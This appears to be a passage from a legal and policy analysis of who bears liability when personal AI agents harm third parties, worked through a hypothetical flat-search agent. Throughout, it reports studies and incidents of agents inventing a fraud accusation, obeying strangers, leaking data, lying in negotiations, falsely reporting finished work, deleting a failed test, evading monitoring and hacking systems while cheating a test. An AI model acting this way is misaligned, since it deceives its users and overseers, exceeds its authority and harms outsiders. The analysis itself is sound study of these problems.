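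Besides the tip, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on an outside server through a software flaw and got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that the company's models had also filed visa forms during tests. Anthropic has since cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

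Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Ana's agent may have invented the fraud charge in much the same way, as a plausible reason for turning down a flat, but the accusation could still harm the landlord.

The household exemption did not apply here, because a company ran the test. But the aftermath supports regulating suppliers. Anthropic had records of what its models did, so it could look for similar acts and change the set-up of all its tests at once. A household has neither the records nor anyone to read them. However, a landlord could lose several tenants in those ten weeks, so a check before the message goes out would protect him better than a supplier's monitoring alone.

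### Agents with email and chat accounts

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) examines how AI agents behave when strangers can write to them. Shapira and colleagues gave several agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes in good faith and sometimes trying to make them misbehave. Across the eleven cases the study describes, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and picked up unsafe practices from one another. Some were vulnerable to people posing as someone else. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed it had not.

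An agent that discloses its stored information can expose anyone who has written to its user. A landlord might get Ana's agent to disclose its notes on the other 59 landlords. Ana would not know, so a legal duty on her to keep the notes confidential would do little to prevent this. Only the software's developer can make it distinguish its owner from a stranger.

The false reports of finished work are a problem for the lighter duties that could accompany a narrower exemption, because those duties depend on agents that correct entries and stop writing when asked. An agent might tell both Ana and a landlord that it had deleted an entry and still use that entry the next day. Before lawmakers impose these duties on users, someone, most obviously the supplier, would have to test whether the software performs them.

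The researchers were looking for failures and chose which ones to describe, so the eleven cases do not show how often an ordinary user's agent would fail.

### Bargaining between agents

A third party can also lose out because the other side has a better agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had one agent sell real consumer products to another and compared the prices different models got. Some models got significantly better deals for their side than others. Agents also made mistakes that would have cost a real user money, such as exceeding the budget or accepting an unreasonable price.

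Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which agents for invented customers search for invented businesses, question them and pay them. All the models tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying quickly over offering better quality. If Ana's agent chose this way, a landlord whose own agent replied overnight would beat one who offered a better flat the next morning, and the slower landlord would lose a tenant even though nobody had broken a rule.

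Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a trial with real belongings and real people, who, unlike simulated customers, could say whether they felt cheated. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents traded on Slack for a week without consulting anyone.

The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5 instead, the small model that later sent the false tip. Participants did not know that the models differed or which run would count. Afterwards they exchanged goods according to one of the all-Opus runs, which had produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

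People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with the weaker model. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The mean price in the market was about $20.

| Result | Opus 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price obtained for a broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller | $65 | $38 |
| Price obtained for a lab-grown ruby | $65 | $35 |
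| Average fairness rating of deals, from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 | 4.06 |

Most of them did not notice. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference either, after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

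The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, the sums were small, and nobody lost money to a better model because the real exchange used Opus on both sides. Strangers with more at stake might bargain harder or check the result more carefully. If the same proportional gap held for furniture worth €1,000, an outgoing tenant with the weaker agent would lose more than €100 to Ana and probably think the price fair, while Ana would lose money if her agent were the weaker one.

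None of this supports narrowing the household exemption. Even with a right to see the data Ana holds, the tenant would not learn that Ana's agent was better at haggling, and ordinary contract law would not compensate the tenant. Suppliers could publish how well their agents negotiate, but that would mainly help people choose an agent for themselves.

In one Project Deal exchange, an agent arranging an afternoon with a colleague's dog lied to the other agent, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Nobody had asked for the detail, and it did no harm there, but an agent haggling over furniture could invent a rival offer in the same way.

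### How common such harm is

Nobody counts what home agents do, so no one can calculate a rate from these incidents. Even a low rate could matter. If 100,000 people ran agents that each sent ten messages a day, and one message in a million were defamatory, there would be one victim a day, and most victims would never find out. The few known cases are consistent with that rate, a much lower one, or a much higher one.

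The closest thing to a measured rate comes from programming. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. The people misled were mostly the agents' own users, so these figures don't directly measure what happens to third parties such as landlords. They do suggest that agents overstep during ordinary work, without anyone trying to provoke them.

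News coverage favours striking stories and victims who can tell them. Shambaugh is a programmer who could analyse the agent's activity and publish the results on a blog. Few landlords could do the same. Coverage also favours acts that were public from the start, which the exemption no longer protects. The three options differ most over private files and messages to a single recipient, which are the least likely to become publicly known. The shortage of cases is therefore weak support for the exemption.

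Other reports overstate what agents have done. 404 Media warns that agents are being "overhyped and misrepresented" and that Moltbook contained a lot of activity by humans posing as AI. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans were behind 54 percent of the activity on Moltbook.

Laboratory results are also hard to apply to homes. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and giving it a false explanation made them worse. Tests like these may therefore make agents look more dangerous than they are.

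That reassurance may not apply to a home agent whose user has rewritten its character file, switched models or told it to stop asking for permission. Suppliers of hosted models could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many agent sessions they handle and how many complaints they receive from third parties.

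## Who pays when the user did not intend the harm

Even if personal agents rarely harm outsiders, someone bears the loss when they do. Suppose the landlord who received the false accusation repeats it, and the accused landlord loses a tenant and €2,000 in rent. Ana meant him no harm and never saw the message, but the household exemption does not protect her from a lawsuit under ordinary law.

The exemption removes one useful claim. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial loss and distress caused by a breach of the regulation. The CJEU has held that courts must presume the controller is at fault unless it proves otherwise. If Ana is exempt, the landlord cannot use this presumption, and most of his other options require him to prove facts about a program that ran overnight on her computer.

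### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. This duty is broad in California. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, an analysis of a bill on AI, cites the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill". European countries have similar duties but differ over which losses count. French law can compensate any kind of loss. Germany's general negligence provision protects life, health, property and similar rights but not money as such, so the landlord would need the special rule on false statements that endanger someone's livelihood. English courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss caused by carelessness.

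It is hard to prove that an agent's user was careless because nobody has settled what a careful user does. Ana might have been careless to go to bed while the agent worked, to leave its approval step switched off, or to choose a cheap model. The landlord could point to published cases of agents inventing facts, and each new case makes it harder for a user to say they didn't expect it. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which warns that what passes for reasonable care today may look like negligence once industry standards are established.

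The landlord must also show that more care would have prevented his loss. Ana can answer that she would have approved all 60 messages without reading them. The best evidence is in the agent's logs on her computer. English and American courts can order her to hand them over, but courts in much of continental Europe have narrower powers to do so.

He could instead sue the model's supplier in negligence for releasing a model that generates false accusations. He would have to prove what a reasonable supplier would have tested for and fixed, which is difficult for an outsider.

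Even with better evidence, a careful user's agent will still sometimes cause harm, and negligence law leaves that loss with the victim. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

### A €10 precaution

Courts and economists often judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it avoids, a method the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Suppose Ana spends €10 worth of her time per search approving her agent's messages, and this cuts the chance of a €2,000 loss from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The expected harm (the loss multiplied by its probability) falls from €40 to €10. Approving the messages avoids €30 of expected harm for €10 of her time, so Ana would be negligent to skip it.

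Under strict liability, a person pays for the harm even after taking reasonable care. The table compares the two rules.

| Average cost per search | Without the approval step | With the approval step |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's time | €0 | €10 |
| Expected harm | €40 | €10 |
| Total | €40 | €20 |
| Ana's share under negligence | €40 | €10 |
| Ana's share under strict liability | €40 | €20 |
| Landlord's share under negligence | €0 | €10 |
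| Landlord's share under strict liability | €0 | €0 |

Both rules give Ana a reason to use the step. One search in 200 still harms a landlord, and the rules differ over who bears the remaining €10 loss. Under negligence, the landlord bears it because Ana was careful. Under strict liability, Ana bears it, or the supplier does if the law makes the supplier liable.

Strict liability also affects whether she uses an agent at all. Suppose the agent's search is worth €15 more to her than searching by hand. Under negligence she will run it because it costs her only €10, even though the total cost is €20. Under strict liability she will search by hand unless she can find a safer agent.

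Because the step would prevent three out of four harms, its absence probably caused the landlord's loss. If the step cut the risk only from 2 percent to 1.2 percent, omitting it would still be negligent, since it would prevent €16 of expected loss for €10. But it would then prevent only 40 percent of harms, so a court that requires causation to be more likely than not would reject the landlord's claim, and the careless user would pay nothing.

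The table's figures hold only if every victim finds out, sues and wins. If only one in five does, a user who skips the step expects to pay €8 and saves €10, so neither rule gives her a financial reason to be careful. The step saves her money only if more than a quarter of victims succeed under negligence, or more than a third under strict liability. The threshold is higher under strict liability because a careful user still pays for some harm. Since many victims of private messages never find out, the true share could easily be below either threshold.

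### The law of principal and agent

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) examines how well the rules for human agents suit AI agents, but does not suggest that courts can apply them directly. He relies on the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, under which a principal is liable for an agent's wrongful act in two situations that matter here.

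The first is when the agent acted within its actual authority or the principal adopted the act afterwards. The landlord would have to prove that Ana authorised the accusation or approved it once she knew. She told her agent to find and secure a flat, which does not plausibly include accusing anyone of fraud.

The second is when the principal was negligent in choosing, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent. This helps the landlord more, because he could argue that Ana picked software with a poor record and then went to sleep. But he would again face the difficulties of proving negligence, and the rule covers only foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that this limit is appropriate for agents that behave so unpredictably.

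The comparison with human agents also fails for a more basic reason. A principal normally answers for a wrong the agent committed, but software has no legal duties and so cannot commit a wrong. Liability also tends to depend on how much control the principal has. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver, who warns that operators could escape liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Ana would then improve her legal position by switching off the approval step and never reading the logs.

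Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to compensate for it. For the accusation, the answer to both questions is probably the company that hosts the model. For Marek's altered model, the answer to the first is probably Marek, but he may not have much money.

Kolt also notes that agency law expects more care from an agent with special skills. A purpose-built flat-hunting agent would therefore have to meet a higher standard than a general one. He warns that this could discourage well-resourced developers from building specialised agents and leave the work to companies that do it less safely.

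The security expert Bruce Schneier is more confident about the analogy. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. His examples include a German ruling in June that made Google liable for its AI search summaries and Air Canada's failed attempt to disown a discount its chatbot had promised. Both defendants were companies, and Schneier's main worry is that firms would replace staff with software to avoid liability. That worry doesn't apply to Ana, who has no staff. Still, she would have been responsible for the accusation if she had typed it herself, and it would be odd if delegating the work excused her entirely.

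The analogy can also apply to suppliers. PYMNTS reports that an American court let discrimination claims proceed against the software company Workday on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. A landlord might similarly argue that the company behind a hosted assistant acts as Ana's agent and is liable for its own wrongs.

### Animals and vehicles

The owner of an animal or a vehicle often pays without being at fault. The victim only has to prove that the animal or vehicle caused the damage and that the defendant kept it.

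Germany makes the keeper of a pet strictly liable, while a farmer whose livelihood depends on a working animal can avoid liability by proving that he took care. The private person has the heavier burden here, whereas in data protection law he has the lighter one. England's Animals Act 1971 imposes strict liability for dangerous species. For other animals, strict liability generally requires that the keeper knew about the characteristic that made the particular animal dangerous. A similar test for agents would make a user liable if she had already seen her agent invent accusations.

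*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard that draws on medieval English animal law. They sort AI systems by risk and by whether anyone can be held accountable for them. A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a pet dog, and the owner pays for what it does. A high-risk system under human control is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. An open-source model that thousands of people copy and alter is like a fox, because no single organisation answers for every version. Its creator could still be liable for deliberately sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness. A high-risk system that nobody controls or answers for is like a wolf.

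Under this scheme, Ana's agent would count as a pet dog and Marek's perhaps as a pit bull. The scheme is useful because it distinguishes the person who keeps a system from the person who made it. However, a company that hosts a model can still change the model's behaviour overnight, unlike a breeder who has sold a dog.

Car liability law is a more complete precedent. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries and property damage from its operation even if nobody drove carelessly, and must carry insurance. The victim therefore doesn't have to prove fault and can claim from a solvent insurer.

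Neither precedent would help the accused landlord as it stands, because both cover injury and property damage, and he has lost only money. Extending strict liability to every financial loss would go too far, because an agent could cost a landlord the same €2,000 by truthfully reporting his fraud conviction or by finding its user a better flat. Legislators would have to define the wrongful acts, such as making false statements of fact about a named person, for which users or suppliers must pay however careful they were.

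### Things in one's keeping

Article 1242 of the French Civil Code makes people strictly liable for damage caused by things of any kind in their keeping. The victim must prove that the thing played an active part in the damage and that the defendant had its use, direction and control. The keeper avoids liability only by proving an unforeseeable and unavoidable outside event or the victim's own fault. France's highest civil court adopted the use, direction and control test in 1941, when it held that a doctor whose car had been stolen was no longer its keeper when the thief killed a man with it. In 1984 it held that a three-year-old who injured a playmate with a stick was the stick's keeper, so the rule requires no moral blame.

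The landlord would first have to persuade a court that software counts as a "thing". Judges developed the rule for physical objects and have not settled whether it extends to programs. He would then have to show that Ana was the keeper. French courts sometimes separate control over a thing's structure from control over its behaviour, a distinction that arose after oxygen cylinders exploded during a delivery. Ana directs what her agent does, but the supplier of a hosted model controls its internal workings. If she ran an open-weight model at home, she would control much more of those workings herself.

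CIANum suggests giving users an emergency stop button for their agents. That would protect third parties, but it would also strengthen the argument that the user is the keeper. If an outsider took over Ana's agent by hiding instructions in an email, she could compare herself to the doctor whose car was stolen.

Even a landlord who won both arguments could not use Article 1242 to sue over the accusation. French courts generally require defamation claims to follow an 1881 press law, which has its own defences and usually a three-month time limit. Article 1242 is more likely to help when an agent destroys something, such as a landlord's booking calendar.

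### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has modernised strict liability for products but not for users. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), it entered into force in December 2024, and member states must implement it by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market from that date, while older products stay under the 1985 law, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

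The directive removes that doubt. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered a type of damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused it. They need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses and the product's ability to keep learning after release.

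The directive also makes these points easier to prove. If the victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the victim shows that this is likely. The landlord would not have to explain how a language model invented a fraud. He would still have to persuade the court that one false message among thousands of accurate ones makes an agent defective, and nobody yet knows how reliable the public is entitled to expect an agent to be.

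His claim fails over the type of loss, however strong his evidence. The directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally.

It also covers the financial losses that result from such damage. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves make a manufacturer liable, so the lost rent doesn't count. The deleted booking calendar doesn't count either, because a landlord uses it for business. If Ana's agent deleted her sister's family photographs from a shared folder, the sister might have a claim, unless she could restore them from a backup at no cost. Someone who developed a diagnosed illness after a defective agent sent them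 threatening messages for weeks might also have a claim.

#### Free software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A non-profit organisation that gives software away is generally exempt. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for the software or requires personal data for reasons other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. The foundation behind OpenClaw charges nothing and collects almost no data, so it is probably not liable under the directive.

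A company that sold computers with OpenClaw installed would be liable for defects in the software, although the foundation would not. A company that charges for access to its model supplies a commercial product, even if the user connects it to free software. Open-weight models are harder to classify. A company might release one for free to attract customers to its paid services. That looks commercial, and the directive covers commercial products supplied for free. People could also dispute whether a model is open-source if its developer has not shared the code or data used to train it.

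#### Why users are not liable

The directive's list of who can be liable includes manufacturers of products and components, importers and, in some circumstances, distributors and online marketplaces, but not users. A person who makes a product for their own use counts as a manufacturer, and someone who substantially modifies a product can become its manufacturer. However, the directive applies only to products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity. Marek altered his agent for a private quarrel, so he is not liable under the directive, although a business that sold copies of the altered agent would be.

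Suppliers also cannot exclude their liability by contract, and a contract between Ana and her supplier would not bind the landlord anyway. If an intruder exploited a security flaw that made the agent defective, the supplier would still owe the victim the full amount.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The presumption would have applied to private users only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. Marek would probably have met this test, but Ana probably would not have. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Ana's landlord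 would therefore have to rely on national rules on negligence and false statements, which differ between countries.

### California's AB 316

Air Canada had argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, rules out a similar defence. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

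The law has no exception for private users and does not require a business purpose. CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) describes it as covering "a person or company". If Ana or Marek lived in California, they could not defend themselves by blaming the agent. The AI Act, by contrast, exempts both of them from a deployer's duties.

However, AB 316 does not make anyone liable. The landlord would still have to establish a claim, such as defamation or negligence, and Ana could contest causation and foreseeability. She cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but she can argue that she could not have foreseen a false accusation of fraud, even though the two arguments rest on almost the same facts. The law will probably matter most where a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm but not the particular act, as when someone runs an agent known to invent things.

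The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, while the California Federation of Labor Unions supported it.

### Acts for which no one may be liable

The gap is wider when the law defines the wrong by what a person intended. Suppose Ana's agent, while looking for vacant flats, guesses the password to a letting agency's booking system. The main US hacking statute, the CFAA, requires intentional access. Neither Ana nor the agent's developer intended it to break in, and a court cannot convict the agent because it is not a person.

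*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, on acts by AI agents that would be crimes if a human committed them: "And yet no one could be liable under current law." His warning applies only to some cases, since a careless user could still owe damages in negligence. But the agency's loss may be only lost business, which negligence law often does not compensate.

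AI agents have already broken into systems during tests. In July 2026, according to Farrar, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may offer no clear-cut way to hold the companies responsible. That case at least involved a known company that had designed the test, whereas a household's agent could break into a system with nobody watching.

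### American proposals of autumn 2026

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. He and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law works better than regulation. But Bessent's principle goes further than existing law, which often holds creators liable only if a victim can prove fault or a defect.

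One of two proposals in Congress to change the law is the AI Agent Accountability Act, announced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As 葉 (2026) explains in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill sets different tests for operators and developers of agents. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking. Both could face criminal as well as civil liability, and state attorneys general could bring cases. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

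The bill would narrow the gap Weil describes, mainly for developers. Ana would probably escape liability as her agent's operator because she did not know it would guess a password. Someone who watched an agent break into one system and let it continue might be liable.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act in October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. An earlier bill from 2025, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, would have applied product liability law to AI systems, allowing claims for defective design and failure to warn.

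| Approach | Who could be liable | What the victim must show | Who bears the remaining €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law, as the White House prefers | Users or suppliers, depending on the claim | Usually fault or a defect | Usually the victim |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Operators and developers | Hacking, plus the operator's knowledge or the developer's lack of reasonable safeguards | The victim, if both were careful |
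| Trahan's draft | Developers | Harm from the AI, but not carelessness | The developer |

Only Trahan's draft would move the cost of unavoidable accidents away from the victim. It would help the accused landlord only if the final text covers financial loss. A developer with a million customers could spread the cost by charging each of them slightly more. The developer of a free open-weight model has no such customers and might stop releasing models, or continue from a country where American courts have little power. A developer would also find it unfair to pay for Marek's alterations, so the law would need an exception for cases where someone has removed the safeguards.

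### Users who cannot pay

A victim who wins in court can collect little from someone with little money, and that person also has less reason to take care. If Ana has only €400, a 2 percent chance of having to pay costs her €8 on average, however large the landlord's loss. The approval step costs €10, so the threat of a lawsuit will not persuade her to use it.

Insurance could pay for the harm, but ordinary home policies are poorly suited to harm caused by agents. Many include personal liability cover, and a user could argue that an act she neither wanted nor expected was an accident. However, standard American homeowners' policies cover liability for bodily injury and property damage. Cover for defamation usually requires an optional extension, which excludes statements the policyholder knew to be false. British home policies also concentrate on injury and property damage. Germany's model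 terms for private liability policies exclude claims closely connected with unwanted bulk electronic messages, and an insurer might try to apply that exclusion to Ana's 60 enquiries.

Few home policies mention AI agents, so cover depends on general wording. Some insurers may exclude them explicitly. Standard forms for American business policies have included optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026, and home insurers could copy them if claims become common.

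Legislators could instead require insurance, as they do for cars. An insurer that expected to pay €40 per search without the approval step and €10 with it could offer a discount of up to €30 to users who kept the step on. Even a user with no savings would then have a reason to spend €10 on the step. However, the insurer would need a way to check the setting, and most households would resent having to insure a program that mainly orders groceries. Requiring insurance only for agents with certain abilities, such as writing to strangers or making payments without approval, would exempt the safest uses.

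When insurance does not compensate the victim, a fund could. The Product Liability Directive lets member states run compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims when nobody can be held liable or the liable company is insolvent. These schemes would cover only the types of damage the directive recognises, so legislators would have to extend them before they could help the landlord. A levy on companies that host models could finance the fund, but their customers would then also pay for harm done by agents whose models run entirely at home.

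## Whether an agent's action can be traced to a person

The accused landlord can sue Ana only if he can find out that the message came from her. Anyone who suspects that an AI agent has harmed them faces three questions: whether an agent did it, whose agent it was, and what that person had authorised. Answering one often doesn't answer the others. A phone number can lead the landlord to Ana without showing whether she or her agent wrote the message, and a complete log of the agent's work doesn't help him if he doesn't know whose computer it is on.

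### Following the accusation back to Ana

Ana's agent is easy to trace because it uses her own WhatsApp account. The landlord who received the accusation can see her number and probably knows her name, since she was asking about a flat. If he passes the message on, the accused landlord knows whom to sue. But neither landlord can tell from the message whether Ana or her agent wrote it, so she could blame the agent even if she had typed it herself.

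Suppose instead that the agent had sent the accusation by email, from an address it had opened that night under an invented name. The accused landlord would have to work back through five sets of records:

1. **Mail account.** The email shows which company's service sent it, but large mail services usually leave out the sender's internet address. The company has that address in its sign-in records, perhaps with a phone number for recovering the account. It will normally disclose them only to the police or under a court order.
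2. **Internet address.** An internet provider can look up which customer was using the address at the time. Many providers put several customers behind one address, so the landlord also needs the exact time and a technical detail called the port number, which the mail company may not have kept. If the agent used a VPN, which relays traffic through another company's address, that company may have no records at all.
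3. **Household.** The provider knows who pays for the connection, which could be Ana's flatmate.
4. **Device.** The home router may have a short-lived record of which devices were connected, but nobody outside the household can see it.
5. **Agent log.** OpenClaw saves transcripts of its sessions on the user's machine. They would show Ana's instruction, the model's replies and the command that sent the email. This is the only record that could answer all three questions, and Ana can edit or delete it.

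The landlord also has to act quickly because some internet providers delete their records within days, but he may not hear of the accusation for months.

How much evidence exists outside the home depends on where the agent's software and model run.

| Record | Hosted assistant | Local software, company's model | Software and model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, messaging and bank records | Held by those companies | Held by those companies | Held by those companies |
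| Internet address in those records | Usually the supplier's | Ana's household's | Ana's household's |
| Text sent to and from the model | Held by the supplier | Held by the model's supplier for a limited time | Only on Ana's machine |
| Log of the agent's actions | Held by the supplier | Only on Ana's machine | Only on Ana's machine |

If Ana runs the model at home, the mail company and the internet provider still have records that can identify her, but no outside company has a copy of what she asked for and what the model wrote. The supplier of a hosted model does have that text, and can link it to her access key and the key to whoever pays for it.

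CIANum points out that establishing liability for an agent's mistake means retracing the agent's steps and working out what the agents and the user each did. It proposes a record for every task that would also list the exchanges between agents and outside services in chronological order. At home, however, only the user would keep this record, and the user has the most to lose from it.

Software could make tampering detectable by computing a hash of the log each night, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and sending it to an outside timestamping service. The codes would not reveal Ana's messages, but if she later rewrote the log, it would no longer match them. This would mainly help honest users who want a court to believe their logs, because Marek, the invented neighbour who altered an agent to harass a former business partner, would switch the feature off.

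### Telling an agent from a person

A website can learn more about a visitor than a landlord can learn about the sender of a message. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, built test sites behind common defences against bots, including CAPTCHAs, puzzles that take computing time to solve, and tools from the web security company Cloudflare. They then told six AI agents to visit. Some agents got past every defence, but the researchers could still distinguish all six from humans, and from one another, by combining technical details of the network connection, the request and the browser. The method worked on agents running on a user's own machine as well as those in the cloud, and attempts to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect.

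Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, also recorded how agents moved the mouse, typed and scrolled. Claude's and Gemini's agents had almost identical network settings but handled the page differently. In a controlled test of six agents, human visitors and older crawlers, a simple classifier always identified the type of agent correctly. It was much less accurate when given only the first three requests.

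These methods identify the software but not its user. People who run the same open-source agent in the same way may be indistinguishable to the site. The methods also work only if the agent visits a website set up to detect it, so they would not help a landlord who has only a WhatsApp message or an email.

Few agents identify themselves voluntarily. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was AI, although EU law now requires many suppliers to build in such a notice. Seven published stable identifying details that a website could check. At least six imitated human browsing, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that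 companies defend their agents' conduct on websites by arguing that the agents act for users, much as Perplexity did against Amazon.

### Signed web requests

The most advanced technical proposal would let agents prove who vouches for them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on it. The group's charter, *Web Bot Auth*, sets the goals of authenticating automated visitors and giving websites more information about their operators. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, wrote the current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

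The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. Whenever the agent requests a page, it signs part of the request with the private key and sends the address of the public key. The signed part includes at least the site's name and the signature's start and expiry times. The site fetches the public key and checks that it matches the signature. It can then recognise the same operator on later visits, and limit or block it, even if the agent's internet address changes.

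A valid signature shows only that someone who controls the private key signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not identify the agent's operator or prove that the agent is harmless or has permission to make the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

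The signature also does not have to cover the body of the request, which contains whatever the agent types into a form. If Ana's agent had entered the accusation in a property site's contact form, a valid signature would not by itself prove that the agent had sent those words. Someone who had observed an earlier signed request might be able to reuse its signature on that site until it expired. An agent can prevent this by signing the message text too, but the draft does not require it.

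An action taken under an authenticated agent identity may not have involved a language model. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can use such an identity. A person could therefore send an abusive message through a signed connection and blame the agent.

Signing suits hosted assistants better than agents people run at home. A company can sign every request on its own servers and use its customer records to find the user. The foundation behind OpenClaw could not safely put one private key in every copy of its software, because anyone could extract the key and sign as the foundation. Each user could publish a separate key, but Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individuals because such keys would let sites track people. The IETF group planned from the start to leave users unidentified. Its slides from the meeting that discussed the charter, *Web Bot Auth BoF*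 (2025), list agents that act for end users "without identification of a specific end user".

Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues studied, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests when data collection ended. Websites may be ready for signing before agents are. Cloudflare already recognises signed agents, and Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7 percent of websites used its services in May 2026.

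### Identifiers for agents

An identifier that an agent presents wherever it acts could help a victim find the agent's user. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that a unique identifier could link an act to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that runs it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea for individual instances of a system, each roughly equivalent to one user's chat session. The identifier need not contain the user's name, because the company running the agent can keep the link between them in its own database.

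Chan and colleagues use an invented phone scam to show how identifiers could help trace an agent's action to a person. A user starts an agent, which starts other agents at several companies to make the calls. The telephone service stores each calling agent's identifier with the record of the call. After victims complain, the police take the identifiers to the companies, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links from each calling agent back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that internet addresses might lead the police to the same person, so identifiers might only save time.

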